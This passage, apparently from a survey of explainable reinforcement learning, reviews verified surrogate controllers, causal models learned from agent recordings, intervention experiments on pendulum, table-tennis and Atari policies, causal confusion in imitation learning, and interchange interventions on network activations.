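A proof about a surrogate therefore usually applies to the system only if the surrogate controls it. One exception is a surrogate that is exactly equivalent to the network, because every proof about it also holds for the network. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* (Chang, Dahlin and colleagues, 2023) converts networks with discrete actions into exactly equivalent decision trees. In these networks, each hidden unit either outputs zero or passes on a weighted sum. The tree tests which case applies to each unit until the network's remaining calculation is linear, and then compares the scores of the actions. Verifying the tree was up to 21 times faster than verifying the network on Mountain Car and up to twice as fast on cart-pole. But the tree is still hard to read, because each test involves a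 weighted sum of the features and the tree grows quickly with the number of features and layers.

The other exception keeps the surrogate on standby. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, distilled a pendulum network into the program

torque = −12.05θ − 5.87ω,

where θ is the angle from upright and ω the angular velocity. They then proved that the program never leaves a certain safe region once it is inside. During operation the network controls the pendulum, but if its next action would leave the region, the program's action replaces it. The guarantee covers this combination, and in the pendulum simulations the program never had to step in. Zhu and colleagues warn that the proof does not carry over to the network on its own.

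### Proven failures of short formulas

Proofs can also establish that a surrogate fails. In *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023) compared networks and formulas on the pendulum and cart-pole swing-up tasks. They trained a network with TD3, fitted formulas to its actions by symbolic regression, and tuned the formulas' constants to increase reward. Before tuning, the pendulum formula scored −1,061, compared with −149 for the network. They also distilled a network with ten hidden units and tested the published formula from deep symbolic policy.

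A simulator approximates continuous motion in short steps. The pendulum's standard simulator updates the velocity first and moves the rod with the new velocity, which is called the semi-implicit scheme. The explicit scheme moves the rod with the old velocity. After a single step of 0.05 seconds, the two angles differ by at most about three degrees. These are average returns over 100 episodes:

| Policy | Training simulator | Explicit scheme | Semi-implicit, half-length steps |
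|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 network | −149 | −138 | −298 |
| Small distilled network | −157 | −304 | −311 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −318 |
| Their formula, tuned by evolutionary search | −165 | −659 | −331 |
| Their formula, tuned by gradient | −207 | −604 | −431 |

The network and the published formula look equally good in the training simulator, but the formula fails under the explicit scheme. A return near −300 in the last column means almost unchanged behaviour, because halving the step size doubles the number of rewards in the same period.

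Averages can hide rare failures, so Cyranka and colleagues searched for the worst starting states:

1. Draw a set of starting angles and velocities, run the policy from each for 1,000 steps, and add up the negative rewards as a penalty.
2. Shift the set towards the starts with the highest penalties, and repeat.
3. Look for a stretch of the worst episodes that almost repeats itself, and adjust its states until it closes into a loop.
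4. Try to prove that the loop exists. If there is no loop, prove that the bad episode does.

Under the explicit scheme, the published formula has a 28-step loop in which the rod would turn in full circles forever. The reward in this loop never rises above −0.64 per step. The gradient-tuned formula has such loops even in the training simulator.

Another of their formulas is

torque = −(1.074 ω cos θ + 3.064 sin θ) / 0.482.

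In the training simulator, the formula can leave the rod about 24 degrees from hanging straight down for all 1,000 steps, with a return of −7,483. At that angle, the formula's output exceeds the motor's maximum torque of 2, so the motor applies 2 away from the bottom. Gravity cancels this torque exactly, and the rod never builds up a swing. The worst start found for the TD3 network in the same simulator had a return of −426.

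The proofs use interval arithmetic to rule out rounding errors as the cause. This method replaces every number with a range certain to contain the true value. For example, multiplying a number between 1 and 2 by a number between 3 and 4 gives a number between 3 and 8. Running the simulator on such ranges proves that a bad episode exists, but the ranges widen at each step, so long episodes need very high precision. For loops, Cyranka and colleagues treat all the states as unknowns in one system of equations. They show that a correction procedure brings points closer together throughout a small region around the approximate loop. A standard theorem then implies that the region contains exactly one true solution. In some cases the proof works only for a step length slightly different from the intended one.

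The swing-up task gave a similar ranking. When the scheme changed, average return fell from 383 to 381 for the network, from 333 to 273 for the small network, and from 334 to 220 for the formula. The TD3 network also had very bad starts when the steps were half as long, but they could not prove these because the ranges widened too much. The loops they did prove for it are small oscillations near upright, which reduce the reward only slightly.

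Cyranka and colleagues suggest that robustness increases with the number of parameters. Their evidence is narrow because it comes from only two tasks, with two and four state variables, and the way they tuned the formulas may also have contributed to the result. However, Verma and colleagues found that short programs kept driving on racing tracks where the networks crashed. The proofs apply to particular formulas in particular simulators. They do not establish how often a random start leads to a bad loop, or whether a real pendulum would have one.

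## Causal models learned from recorded behaviour

A surrogate tree can show that an agent in a strategy game builds a supply depot whenever it has few soldiers, but not what the depot is for. Explaining its purpose requires a model of how actions lead to reward, which several methods learn from recordings of an agent's behaviour. These recordings reflect both the agent's choices and how its environment works, so it is often unclear which of the two the resulting model describes.

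### Action influence models

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, add actions to a structural causal model. In their action influence models, every arrow carries the name of the action that produces the effect. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine state variables. Part of its graph looks like this:

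```
workers ─[build depot]→ supply depots ─[train marine]─┐

├→ soldiers ─[attack]→ destroyed units,
                        barracks ──────[train marine]─┘                      destroyed buildings
```

The researchers draw the graph by hand and learn only the equations from data. A variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it. For example, the number of soldiers after "train marine" is a function of the numbers of depots and barracks. Each recorded step updates only the equations for the action taken in that step.

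To answer "why did you do A?", the method follows the arrows from the variable that A changes to the reward. It reports the first variable on this path, the last one before the reward, and the reward. To answer "why not B?", it works out the conditions under which B would have been the best choice and reports how they differ from the actual conditions.

Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. At that moment the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 soldiers, and has destroyed 10 units and 7 buildings.

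1. The path for the depot runs from depots through soldiers to destroyed units and buildings.
2. The path for barracks runs from barracks through soldiers to the same rewards.
3. According to the model, barracks would have been the better choice with 3 depots and everything else unchanged.
4. The two situations differ only in the number of depots, 1 against 3. A template turns this into a sentence: building a depot is more desirable because it gives the agent more depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

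The sentence omits the two numbers, which would be its most informative part. The source of the 3 is also unclear. The published rule recalculates only variables downstream of the barracks, and depots are not among them, so the 3 must have come from a separate estimate of the best number of depots.

This answer does not depend on how the agent chose its action, so an agent that built the depot at random would get the same explanation. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by the same group, acknowledges that the equations model the environment, so the explanations show why an action makes sense rather than why the agent took it.

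The group also measured how well the equations predict the agent's next action, on the assumption that the agent takes whichever action the equations associate with the largest change. As an alternative, they fitted a decision tree to the agent's actions and allowed it only as many leaves as there were actions:

| Task | Causal equations, best of three fits | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 86.0% | 96.8% |
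| Mountain Car | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| Two-legged walker | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% |

On cart-pole the tree consists of a single test, and it still predicts the agent better than the causal model does.

The 2020 method therefore takes the tests that led to an action from the tree and uses the causal graph to remove any test on a variable that is not on the action's path to reward. In one case, the tree's output was "build depot" because the agent had four soldiers and one barracks. Barracks are not on the depot's path, so the explanation mentions only the soldiers and the goal. It is shorter but less faithful to the tree, which also tested the number of barracks.

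### Learning the graph with independence tests

Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, remove the need for a hand-drawn graph. Their graph has arrows from the current state and action to the variables of the next step. It includes an arrow exactly when the current variable still helps predict the next-step variable once all the other current variables, including the action, are known.

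Suppose a lander fires its main engine whenever it is close to the ground. In the recordings, low height is then correlated with a slowing descent. But once the engine power and current velocity are known, height does not help predict the next velocity, so the test correctly draws no arrow from height to the next velocity.

The test needs some randomness in the actions. If the state fully determines the action, knowing the action adds nothing to knowing the state, so the test finds no arrow from the action to any variable. For LunarLander, Yu and colleagues recorded 150,000 steps of a trained policy with noise added, which avoids this problem.

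An action influence model has different arrows for different actions, and nobody can fit a separate graph for every possible engine throttle. The method instead learns one graph for all actions, then a neural network that weights each arrow according to the action:

weight of variable i = exp(kᵢ·q) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(kⱼ·q)).

The network computes the vector q from the action, kᵢ is a learned vector for variable i, and the sum covers all state variables with an arrow to the predicted variable. If two such variables have exponentials of 3 and 1, their weights are 0.6 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 goes to the action. Only variables whose weights exceed a chosen threshold count as causes under that action. The method works for continuous throttle settings because q varies smoothly with the action.

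On an artificial task with a known graph, the method got 99.3% of the action-specific dependencies right, compared with 97.0% for learning a separate graph for each action and 90.0% for using the weights without independence tests. The tests also mattered in Build-Marine, a StarCraft II task in which the agent has to train as many marines as possible in 15 minutes. This agent always built more depots as the game went on, so the network without the tests gave game time a weight of 0.78 as a cause of the number of depots, and adding the tests removed that arrow from the graph.

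To explain an action, the method simulates the next few steps, using the agent's policy to choose the later actions, and follows the causal model's arrows to the reward. In one Build-Marine case, the agent increased the number of depots from 7 to 11. The number of barracks then rose from 1 to 6 over three steps, and after four steps there were six marines and a reward of 6. This chain matches the game's rules, which require a depot to build barracks and barracks to produce marines.

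The graph had no arrow from workers to money, even though workers collect the minerals that pay for everything. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent rarely trying to build more workers. On LunarLander, no variable had an arrow to "the lander is at rest", and they conclude that resting is not an important consideration in the policy. That does not follow, because the recordings may contain too few cases of resting for the test to detect its causes.

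With suitable data, the arrows into the next-step variables are provably the same for every policy. A model of the environment should have this property, but it means that two agents with opposite strategies have the same graph, so the graph alone is not enough to explain why either agent acts as it does.

### CausalXRL

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, drop the actions from the arrows. In a strategy game with many units, they argue, an arrow that shows attackers destroying a base reveals little that a viewer couldn't see by watching. Their main example is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which a blue team, controlled by the agent, fights a red team on a 16 × 16 grid. The method works as follows:

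1. Experts choose the features. In MicroRTS these are counts, such as the number of blue barracks or of red Heavies, a strong type of fighter. They replace a raw state of 6,912 numbers.
2. The researchers replay recorded episodes and store the features every time at least one of them changes.
3. For each ordered pair of features, they fit a model that predicts the change in the second from the current value of the first and of the remaining features. The model, called BART, adds up the predictions of many small regression trees.
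4. They let the model predict the change twice, once with the first feature at its average and once with it one standard deviation higher. The difference is the estimated effect.
5. BART gives many plausible estimates of this effect. If the 2.5th percentile is above zero or the 97.5th is below it, they draw an arrow.

For example, the graph gets an arrow for a negative effect if the middle 95% of the estimates run from −0.9 to −0.1, but no arrow if they run from −0.6 to 0.1.

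The global graph summarises all the recordings. A local graph applies the same fitted models to a single game state and labels each arrow with the size of the effect. In one state, red was producing a Heavy, and the local graph predicted that more blue barracks would lead to more blue Ranged units, which would reduce the number of red Heavies. In the following steps, a Ranged unit from a new barracks killed a red Heavy. The graph also predicted that more blue Heavies would reduce the number of red ones. When Zhang and colleagues simulated this, a blue Heavy killed a red one. Both examples come from the same game state, so they don't show how often such predictions are correct.

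Zhang and colleagues call the percentile rule conservative, but they apply it to 182 possible arrows among 14 features. If none of the effects were real and the ranges behaved like ordinary 95% confidence intervals, about nine arrows would still appear by chance.

The rule also misses real effects. When the researchers widened the required range from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared. These included the arrows from blue bases to blue workers and from red barracks to red Heavies, even though bases produce workers and barracks produce Heavies. At 99%, the graph also lost the two negative arrows between blue Heavies and blue Ranged units. The researchers had interpreted these two arrows as a trade-off in the agent's production, one of the few findings that suggested strategy, but the arrows were among the weaker ones in the graph.

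### Predicting actions and learning quickly

To test whether the local graphs match the agent's behaviour, Zhang and colleagues added the action as a variable and predicted it from the features with arrows to it. Each of these features gives one prediction, and the predictions are averaged with weights based on arrow strength. They compared the method's speed with that of PC and FCI, two standard algorithms that learn causal graphs through independence tests.

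| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Graph learning: PC | FCI | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.8 s | 0.1 s |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 5.1 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 8.7 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 7.4 s | 0.5 s |

The decision tree scores higher on cart-pole, and CausalXRL scores higher elsewhere, by almost six points on MicroRTS-Lite. The causal graph may not be responsible for this gain, because a sum of many trees usually predicts better than a single tree, and the comparison lacks a BART model that predicts the action from all the features without a graph. Each prediction also uses features that the graph does not list as causes, so a high score is possible even if some of the graph's arrows are wrong.

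Zhang and colleagues also selected the test states, keeping only those in which the action had at least one incoming arrow. This excludes the cases where there is no explanation in the graph. They do not report how many states they removed.

CausalXRL learned the MicroRTS-Lite graph about 42 times faster than PC and 15 times faster than FCI. However, its time of 0.5 seconds may not include all of the fitting, because fitting as many as 182 BART models in that time would leave less than three milliseconds for each. The comparison is also of little use for judging the speed of Yu and colleagues' method, which needs only one test for each possible arrow, whereas PC and FCI may need many.

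### Hidden causes

CausalXRL's estimates are causal effects only if no unrecorded factor influences both the first feature and the change in the second. Zhang and colleagues assume this, arguing that their features include all the relevant state variables. The assumption is doubtful for MicroRTS because counts of units don't show where the units are.

Suppose that when red Heavies are close to blue's base, blue has three Ranged units and its workers kill two Heavies. When the Heavies are far away, blue has one Ranged unit and its workers kill none. The recordings then show one more dead Heavy for each additional Ranged unit, even if the Ranged units never hit anything, because both numbers depend on a hidden cause, the distance of the Heavies.

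Zhang and colleagues recognise one such problem. Many things increase together as a game goes on, so they include elapsed time as a feature during training. But elapsed time can stand in only for hidden causes that change with it. Their published procedure also leaves out the current value of the feature whose change it predicts. Red can lose Heavies only if it has some, and if blue builds Ranged units in response to Heavies, there will be many Ranged units when there are Heavies to lose.

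Recording every variable would not always help either. Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, trained two agents to find a reward at the left or right end of a maze. The first agent's training mazes always had sand on the floor when the reward was on the left and grass when it was on the right. The second agent trained on all four combinations. In mazes with the first agent's pairing, both agents went left in 99.6% of cases when the reward was there. When the researchers placed the reward on the left regardless of the floor, the second agent found it in 99.6% of cases, but the first, which was following the floor, found it in only 53.6%.

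No analysis of the undisturbed recordings could have distinguished the two agents, because floor and reward never varied separately. Kekić and colleagues avoid this kind of problem by adding random perturbations to the actions, since no hidden factor can influence the perturbations.

### Separating the game from the policy

Zhang and colleagues describe their graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour over the recorded episodes, not as an attempt "to recover the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations". Even as descriptions of behaviour, the graphs need careful interpretation, because an arrow can restate a rule of the game. One arrow in the global graph runs from blue barracks to blue Lights, another type of fighter, and the researchers read it as "more barracks can produce more Lights". Their table of the game's rules already lists Lights, along with Heavies and Ranged units,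 as units that barracks produce.

A causal model learned from an agent's behaviour can make accurate predictions without describing the agent's policy. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains agents' actions with a learned model of the environment that predicts cart-pole's next state with an R² of 0.999. That accuracy shows that the model has captured the physics of the cart and pole, which would be the same under any policy.

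Changing the policy while keeping the game the same can separate the two. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) provides a formal basis for this, using causal models with an extra node for the mechanism behind each variable. In its example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. Ice makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's decision rule, the ice and the placement of the cheese each have their own mechanism node.

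A mouse that always chooses right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If we change its policy to "always left", the probability falls to 0.30, but the mouse still slips a quarter of the time because the chance of slipping is part of the game and doesn't depend on the policy.

The same check for a MicroRTS graph could run as follows:

1. Record two separate batches of games with the original blue policy and learn a graph from each. Arrows that differ between the batches are unstable even without a change of policy.
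2. Replace blue's policy but keep the map, the rules and red's policy. Useful replacements include a policy that picks random legal actions and one that never builds Lights.
3. Learn a graph from each replacement's games with the same features, the same amount of data and the same percentile rule.
4. Compare the graphs. A stable arrow that changes with blue's policy depends on what blue does. One that stays under very different policies probably comes from the rules or from red's policy.

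The arrow from blue barracks to blue Lights should vanish under the policy that never builds Lights and stay under any policy that builds them regularly. If so, the arrow would show that the original agent uses its barracks to produce Lights, but not when or why. The negative arrows between Heavies and Ranged units are harder to predict, because each unit costs two resources and buying one leaves less for the other under any policy that is short of resources. If these arrows remained under a policy that chooses at random, they would reflect the budget rather than a strategy.

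Zhang and colleagues report no such comparison between agents, and its results would need careful interpretation. An arrow that appears only under a new policy can still describe the game, because the new policy may have explored more. For example, an agent that built more workers in Build-Marine would probably have revealed the missing arrow from workers to money. Comparing only well-trained agents would be a weak test, because agents that pursue the same reward may share a strategy, and arrows that come from that strategy would then look like rules of the game.

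## Experiments that change a policy's actions or surroundings

When two possible causes always occur together in recordings, an experimenter can separate their effects by changing one cause and leaving the other alone. The easiest things to change from outside the network are the environment and the actions the network has output.

### Adding random shifts to the torque

Suppose we shift a pendulum policy's torque at step 40 of every episode by a small random amount, chosen independently of the rod's state. If, over enough episodes, the return averages −148 after shifts of +0.3 and −152 after shifts of −0.3, the shifts must have caused the difference. Their effect includes the policy's responses in later steps.

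Kekić and colleagues shift many steps at once and look for a short account of what the shifts do. Their method, nonlinear targeted causal reduction, produces the two-variable pendulum model mentioned at the start. It works as follows:

1. Draw a pattern of random shifts, one for each of the first 75 steps. Run the policy for 100 episodes and add the same pattern to its torques each time. Repeat this for 100,000 patterns.
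2. Record the angle, angular velocity and torque at each step, and the total reward Y from step 76 to step 200.
3. Set up a function τ that turns the states and torques of a whole episode into one number, Z. This is the high-level cause.
4. Set up a second function ω that turns a pattern of shifts into one number, the amount by which that pattern should move Z.
5. Adjust both functions, together with a small model Y = αZ + constant + noise, until the small model predicts what the shifts do in the real episodes.

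They chose shifts just large enough to lower the return noticeably, because smaller shifts would have produced little effect to learn from and larger ones would have disrupted the behaviour they wanted to explain.

The consistency loss measures how well the fifth step has succeeded:

loss = average over shift patterns i of D(real episodes under i, small model with Z moved by ω(i)).

D is the mismatch between the distributions of Z and Y in the two cases. In the small model, shifts can affect the return, Y, only through Z. Suppose that without shifts Z averages 0 and the return averages −150, α is 20, and ω assigns −0.5 to a certain pattern. The small model then predicts an average Z of −0.5 and an average return of −160. If Z does average −0.5 in the real episodes but the return averages −190, then Z leaves out something that affects the return.

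In practice, D compares only means and variances, and a flexible τ can match those in uninformative ways, for example by giving Z a distribution with several separate peaks. A second term in the loss therefore penalises distributions of Z that are far from a bell curve.

Kekić and colleagues keep τ readable by building it as a sum, with one contribution for each variable at each time step. Each contribution is a weighted sum of Gaussian kernels, which are bell-shaped curves with fixed centres spread over the variable's range. The pendulum model uses 128 kernels per variable and step. Each variable's contributions can be drawn as a heat map, with time on one axis, the variable's value on the other, and colour showing the contribution to Z. The function ω has the same form. Because the contributions are added together, the maps cannot represent combinations of variables, such as an angle that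 is bad only at high speed.

### When the high-level cause is unique

A flexible method might find many different summaries that fit equally well, and then none of them would be a trustworthy explanation. Kekić and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under four conditions:

- Every detailed variable is a function of its causes plus noise, and a shift simply adds to it.
- The noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards, and has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero. Gaussian noise qualifies.
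- The high-level cause has some effect, so α is not zero.
- The small model matches the detailed one exactly under every possible shift of the states and actions.

Then τ is unique, apart from its scale and an added constant. If two summaries both match exactly, they predict the same average return under every shift, so their difference averages to zero under every shift. These averages are the convolution of the difference with the noise distribution, and the condition on the Fourier transform ensures that this convolution is zero everywhere only if the difference is zero everywhere.

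The pendulum experiment doesn't satisfy these conditions. It shifts the torques but not the states, and the simulator adds no noise to the rod's motion, so the required density does not exist. Any real experiment also uses only a finite number of shifts. Kekić and colleagues conjecture that if the shifts leave out a whole region of possible values, infinitely many summaries can reach a consistency loss of zero.

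They tested the method on ten random artificial models built to have a known exact solution. Each model had nine detailed causes and one target, and they used general neural networks for τ and ω instead of kernels. The consistency loss fell almost to zero, and both functions converged to the known solution, which confirms that the training works when an exact solution exists. Training used 10 million shift patterns per model. In smaller artificial models, the bell-curve penalty helped most when the shifts were weak compared with the noise.

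### Pendulum and table tennis

The heat maps for the first pendulum policy showed its clockwise bias, with high values for clockwise swings from the lower right and low values for counter-clockwise swings from the lower left. Kekić and colleagues checked this by comparing the average rewards for the two kinds of start, and found a difference far larger than the statistical error. This comparison is a fair experiment because the environment draws the starting angle at random. An earlier version of the method, with linear functions for τ and ω, missed the bias because a linear function can only represent a larger angle as better or worse on average.

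A second pendulum policy had a different fault. Its ω map indicated that more negative torque would raise the return, especially towards the end of the shifted steps. The policy often failed to hold the rod upright, letting it tip over in the positive direction and then applying positive torque to bring it round in a full circle. More negative torque at the top would have prevented the fall. The linear version also found this fault, since here a shift in one direction raises the return.

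The third policy controlled a simulated robot arm that returns table-tennis balls to a target on the other side. The policy moves the arm's four joints by changing the air pressure in eight air-driven muscles. The maps linked high reward to swinging the arm back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives, and low reward to swinging forward too early. They also indicated that balls are harder to return when they travel towards the outer edge of the table or bounce closer to the net.

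As a check, Kekić and colleagues plotted where 400 missed balls had passed the racket. More had passed above it than below, and more on the outer side than on the inner side. This fits the maps but is not conclusive, because if the ball gun sends more balls to the outer side, more misses will occur there even if those balls are no harder to hit. The findings about the ball also rest on the variation between launches, not on the shifts, since the arm can't change the ball's path before contact.

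These results explain why a policy succeeds or fails in its environment, but not how it chooses its actions. The second pendulum policy's map shows which way to correct the torque, but not which feature of the state led the network to output the wrong torque. The method would produce maps even for a policy that ignored the state and played a fixed sequence of torques. Applying the same shifts to a surrogate would still be a demanding test of whether it succeeds and fails for the same reasons as the policy.

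### The brake light

Changing the surroundings can show what a policy responds to, which matters because a surrogate can choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive by imitating an expert, using images that show the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the expert brakes. The network learns to brake when the light is on, so it fits the recordings well but drives badly. When the dashboard is hidden during training, the same kind of network learns to brake for pedestrians.

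A rule can agree with nearly all of an expert's recorded actions and still fail when it controls the car. Suppose a recording of 10,000 steps contains 100 braking episodes of 20 steps each, and the light shows whether the expert braked in the previous step. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong at the first step of each episode, when the light is still off, and at the first step after each episode, when the light is still on. It makes 200 errors, so it agrees with the expert on 98% of steps. But when the rule controls the car, the light is off at the start, so the rule never brakes and the light never comes on.

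De Haan and colleagues call this causal confusion. They reproduced it by adding the expert's previous action to the inputs in five tasks. In Pong, for instance, they printed a digit for that action in a corner of the screen. The network that saw the digit predicted the expert's held-out actions better than one that didn't, but scored lower when it played. They point to the same pattern in driving experiments in the game Grand Theft Auto V, where one network received the car's past path and the other did not:

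| Input | Prediction error on held-out driving (perplexity) | Distance driven | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With past path | 0.834 | 145 | 6.5 |
| Without past path | 0.989 | 269 | 3.4 |

Their remedy is to find out which inputs the expert really uses. They train a single network while hiding random subsets of the inputs, so that it can imitate the expert with any subset. They then compare subsets in one of two ways. They either ask the expert what to do in the states where policies using different subsets disagree most, or let these policies control the agent and compare their returns. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, has 14 inputs and therefore 16,384 subsets, so they estimate a separate weight for each input instead of trying every subset. On Mountain Car and Hopper, both approaches identified the true causes. DAgger needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on Mountain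 Car and tens of thousands on Hopper, far more than their method. On the Atari games, only comparing returns worked.

In distillation, selecting inputs by return can make the surrogate less faithful to the original policy. If the original uses the brake light but the surrogate drives better without it, comparing returns may remove the light from the surrogate. Querying the original keeps the surrogate's behavior close to the original's.

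### Why queries help, and when they don't

DAgger's queries break the link between the light and braking. When the faulty surrogate drives, it approaches a pedestrian with the light off, and the original policy, when queried, outputs "brake" in each of these states. The surrogate's rule was wrong in 2% of the recorded states but is wrong in all of these new ones, so the next surrogate needs a better rule to match the policy.

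*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes such queries as a general but resource-intensive remedy. It lists recent cases of causal confusion in robots, such as policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It also mentions earlier work that attributes the failures to the change in the states the learner visits, not to causal confusion. The dispute matters little for distillation, because queries to the original policy require almost no resources and address both causes. One can even edit a recorded image to turn the brake light on or off and check whether the original policy's output changes.

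Querying the original policy cannot make up for information that the surrogate lacks. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats the road hazard as a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. A surrogate with the same inputs as the original policy can detect the hazard, but a tree that receives a short list of hand-made features may not. If that list includes the light, it may be the tree's best available predictor of braking.

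Queries also fail if the misleading correlation comes from the environment. The brake light follows the driver's own actions, so that correlation breaks as soon as a different driver takes over. In the mazes of Déletang and colleagues, the floor was correlated with the reward's position no matter who was in control, so DAgger would only collect more mazes with the same correlation.

### The opponent's paddle in Pong

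Atari Pong contains a link of this second kind. The game moves the opponent's paddle towards the ball's height with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues recorded 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 99.6% between the two heights. They looked for this correlation because the SCoBots tree tracked the opponent's paddle and made little use of the ball. They suggest that the paddle may be the more reliable signal because the ball flickers on the screen.

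To test whether this mattered, they ran trained agents in two altered versions of the game. In the first, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both the trees and the networks trained on pixels dropped to about the level of random play. In the second, the opponent returns the ball and then stays still while the ball approaches the agent.

The test with a motionless opponent is more informative than the one with an invisible opponent, which makes the whole image unfamiliar and might cause a network to fail for that reason alone. A motionless opponent looks normal, and a player who watches the ball has no reason to do worse, but a still paddle with a moving ball is still a new combination for the agent.

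Importance maps, which highlight the parts of the image that affect a network's output, had not revealed the shortcut. They marked the ball and both paddles, which looked like sensible play. Delfosse and colleagues then showed that an agent can win without the shortcut by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training a new agent. It scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that had the full list and no other guidance, and it could also play against the invisible opponent.

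### Atari agents in simplified games

The largest test of this kind is by Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They altered 17 Atari games by overwriting values in the game's memory, mostly to make the games easier, and ran agents that had trained only on the originals. These are typical scores in Pong, where the possible range is −21 to 21:

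| Algorithm | Ordinary Pong | Opponent stops after its shot |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Agents trained with five of the six algorithms went from winning to losing badly. IMPALA's score barely changed, given the uncertainty in both figures, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable. IMPALA also used a more complex network than the others, so the algorithm may not be the reason for the difference.

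The same pattern appears in games other than Pong. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, Blüml and colleagues stopped all the cars. IMPALA's score rose slightly, from 33 to 35, but DQN's fell from 27 to 0 and C51's from 32 to 0. In Boxing, changing the colour of the player's figure reduced PPO's score from 99 to −1. Trees from SCoBots lost the least overall, about 20%. Changes of colour hardly affected agents that act on objects, but changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in most of them.

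To confirm that the altered games were easier, the researchers had more than 120 people play 15 of them. People scored higher in 13 of the altered games and lower in Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. But they played the altered version last and could learn as they played, whereas the agents' networks were fixed. The study supports the claim that the changes are easy to adapt to, but it overstates the gap between what people and agents had learned beforehand.

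Blüml and colleagues interpret the agents' performance drops as evidence of shortcuts. A drop shows that a policy depends on something the alteration changed, but it doesn't identify what. The Freeway agents may have learned to wait for a car to pass, which works in ordinary traffic but leaves them stuck when the car never moves. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to her child, but punching monkeys earns more points. With the monkeys disabled, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0, probably because the agent had never learned to climb to the child. If so, the drop reflects what the agent learned to pursue, not necessarily reliance on a misleading cue.

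The theorem of Richens and Everitt requires an agent to choose well under every intervention. Agents that lose at Pong because the opponent pauses are far from meeting this requirement.

### Should a surrogate copy a shortcut?

A tree meant to explain a network's policy should rely on the same features as the network. If the network follows the opponent's paddle, a tree that follows the ball would misrepresent it, however well the tree plays. But for an engineer who wants a replacement controller, removing the opponent from the inputs is a sensible repair.

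Agreement in ordinary Pong can hardly distinguish the two trees, because the ball and the paddle are almost always at the same height. Running both policies in the altered game is better, but two policies can lose for different reasons. The most direct test compares individual actions. Take a recorded state, move the opponent's paddle by 20 pixels, leave the ball where it is, and see which policy's action changes:

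| Whose action changes | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both, in the same way | The surrogate has copied the shortcut |
| Only the original's | The surrogate has lost the shortcut |
| Only the surrogate's | The surrogate has a shortcut that the original lacks |
| Neither | Neither policy uses the paddle in this state |

The complementary test moves the ball and leaves the paddle in place. Both tests have to cover many states, since a policy may use the paddle's position only when the ball is far away.

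If the surrogate has lost the shortcut or added one, the edited states can also serve as training data. The original policy supplies the action for each state, as in DAgger, and the new surrogate has to fit states in which the ball and the paddle are at different heights. Many Atari networks receive several frames at once to detect motion, so each edit has to move the paddle in all of them. Otherwise the paddle appears to jump 20 pixels in an instant, and the network's response reveals little about how it normally plays.

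## Experiments that change a policy's internal activations

Moving the opponent's paddle in a recorded Pong frame shows whether a network's action depends on the paddle's position, but not how the network uses that position to choose the action. Researchers have to change the network's activations to find out whether it computes the quantities in a proposed rule.

### Swapping activations between two runs

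The usual test is the interchange intervention. Suppose the rule uses a variable V, such as "the door is open", and someone has a hypothesis about which activations encode it. The test then takes four steps:

1. Run the network on one state, the source, and store the activations that should encode V.
2. Run it on another state, the base, but overwrite those activations with the stored ones and let the network finish its calculation.
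3. Do the same with the rule, taking V from the source and everything else from the base.
4. Compare the two actions.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, score a rule by its interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the actions match:

accuracy = (1/|X|²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[ N(b, V from s) = R(b, V from s) ].

Here X is the set of states, b is the base and s is the source. N is the network's action after the swap, R is the rule's, and the bracket equals 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise. When there are too many pairs to try, researchers test a random sample. If the accuracy is 1 over all pairs, the rule is a causal abstraction of the network with respect to V. Kekić and colleagues' consistency loss expresses a similar requirement for shifts applied outside the network.

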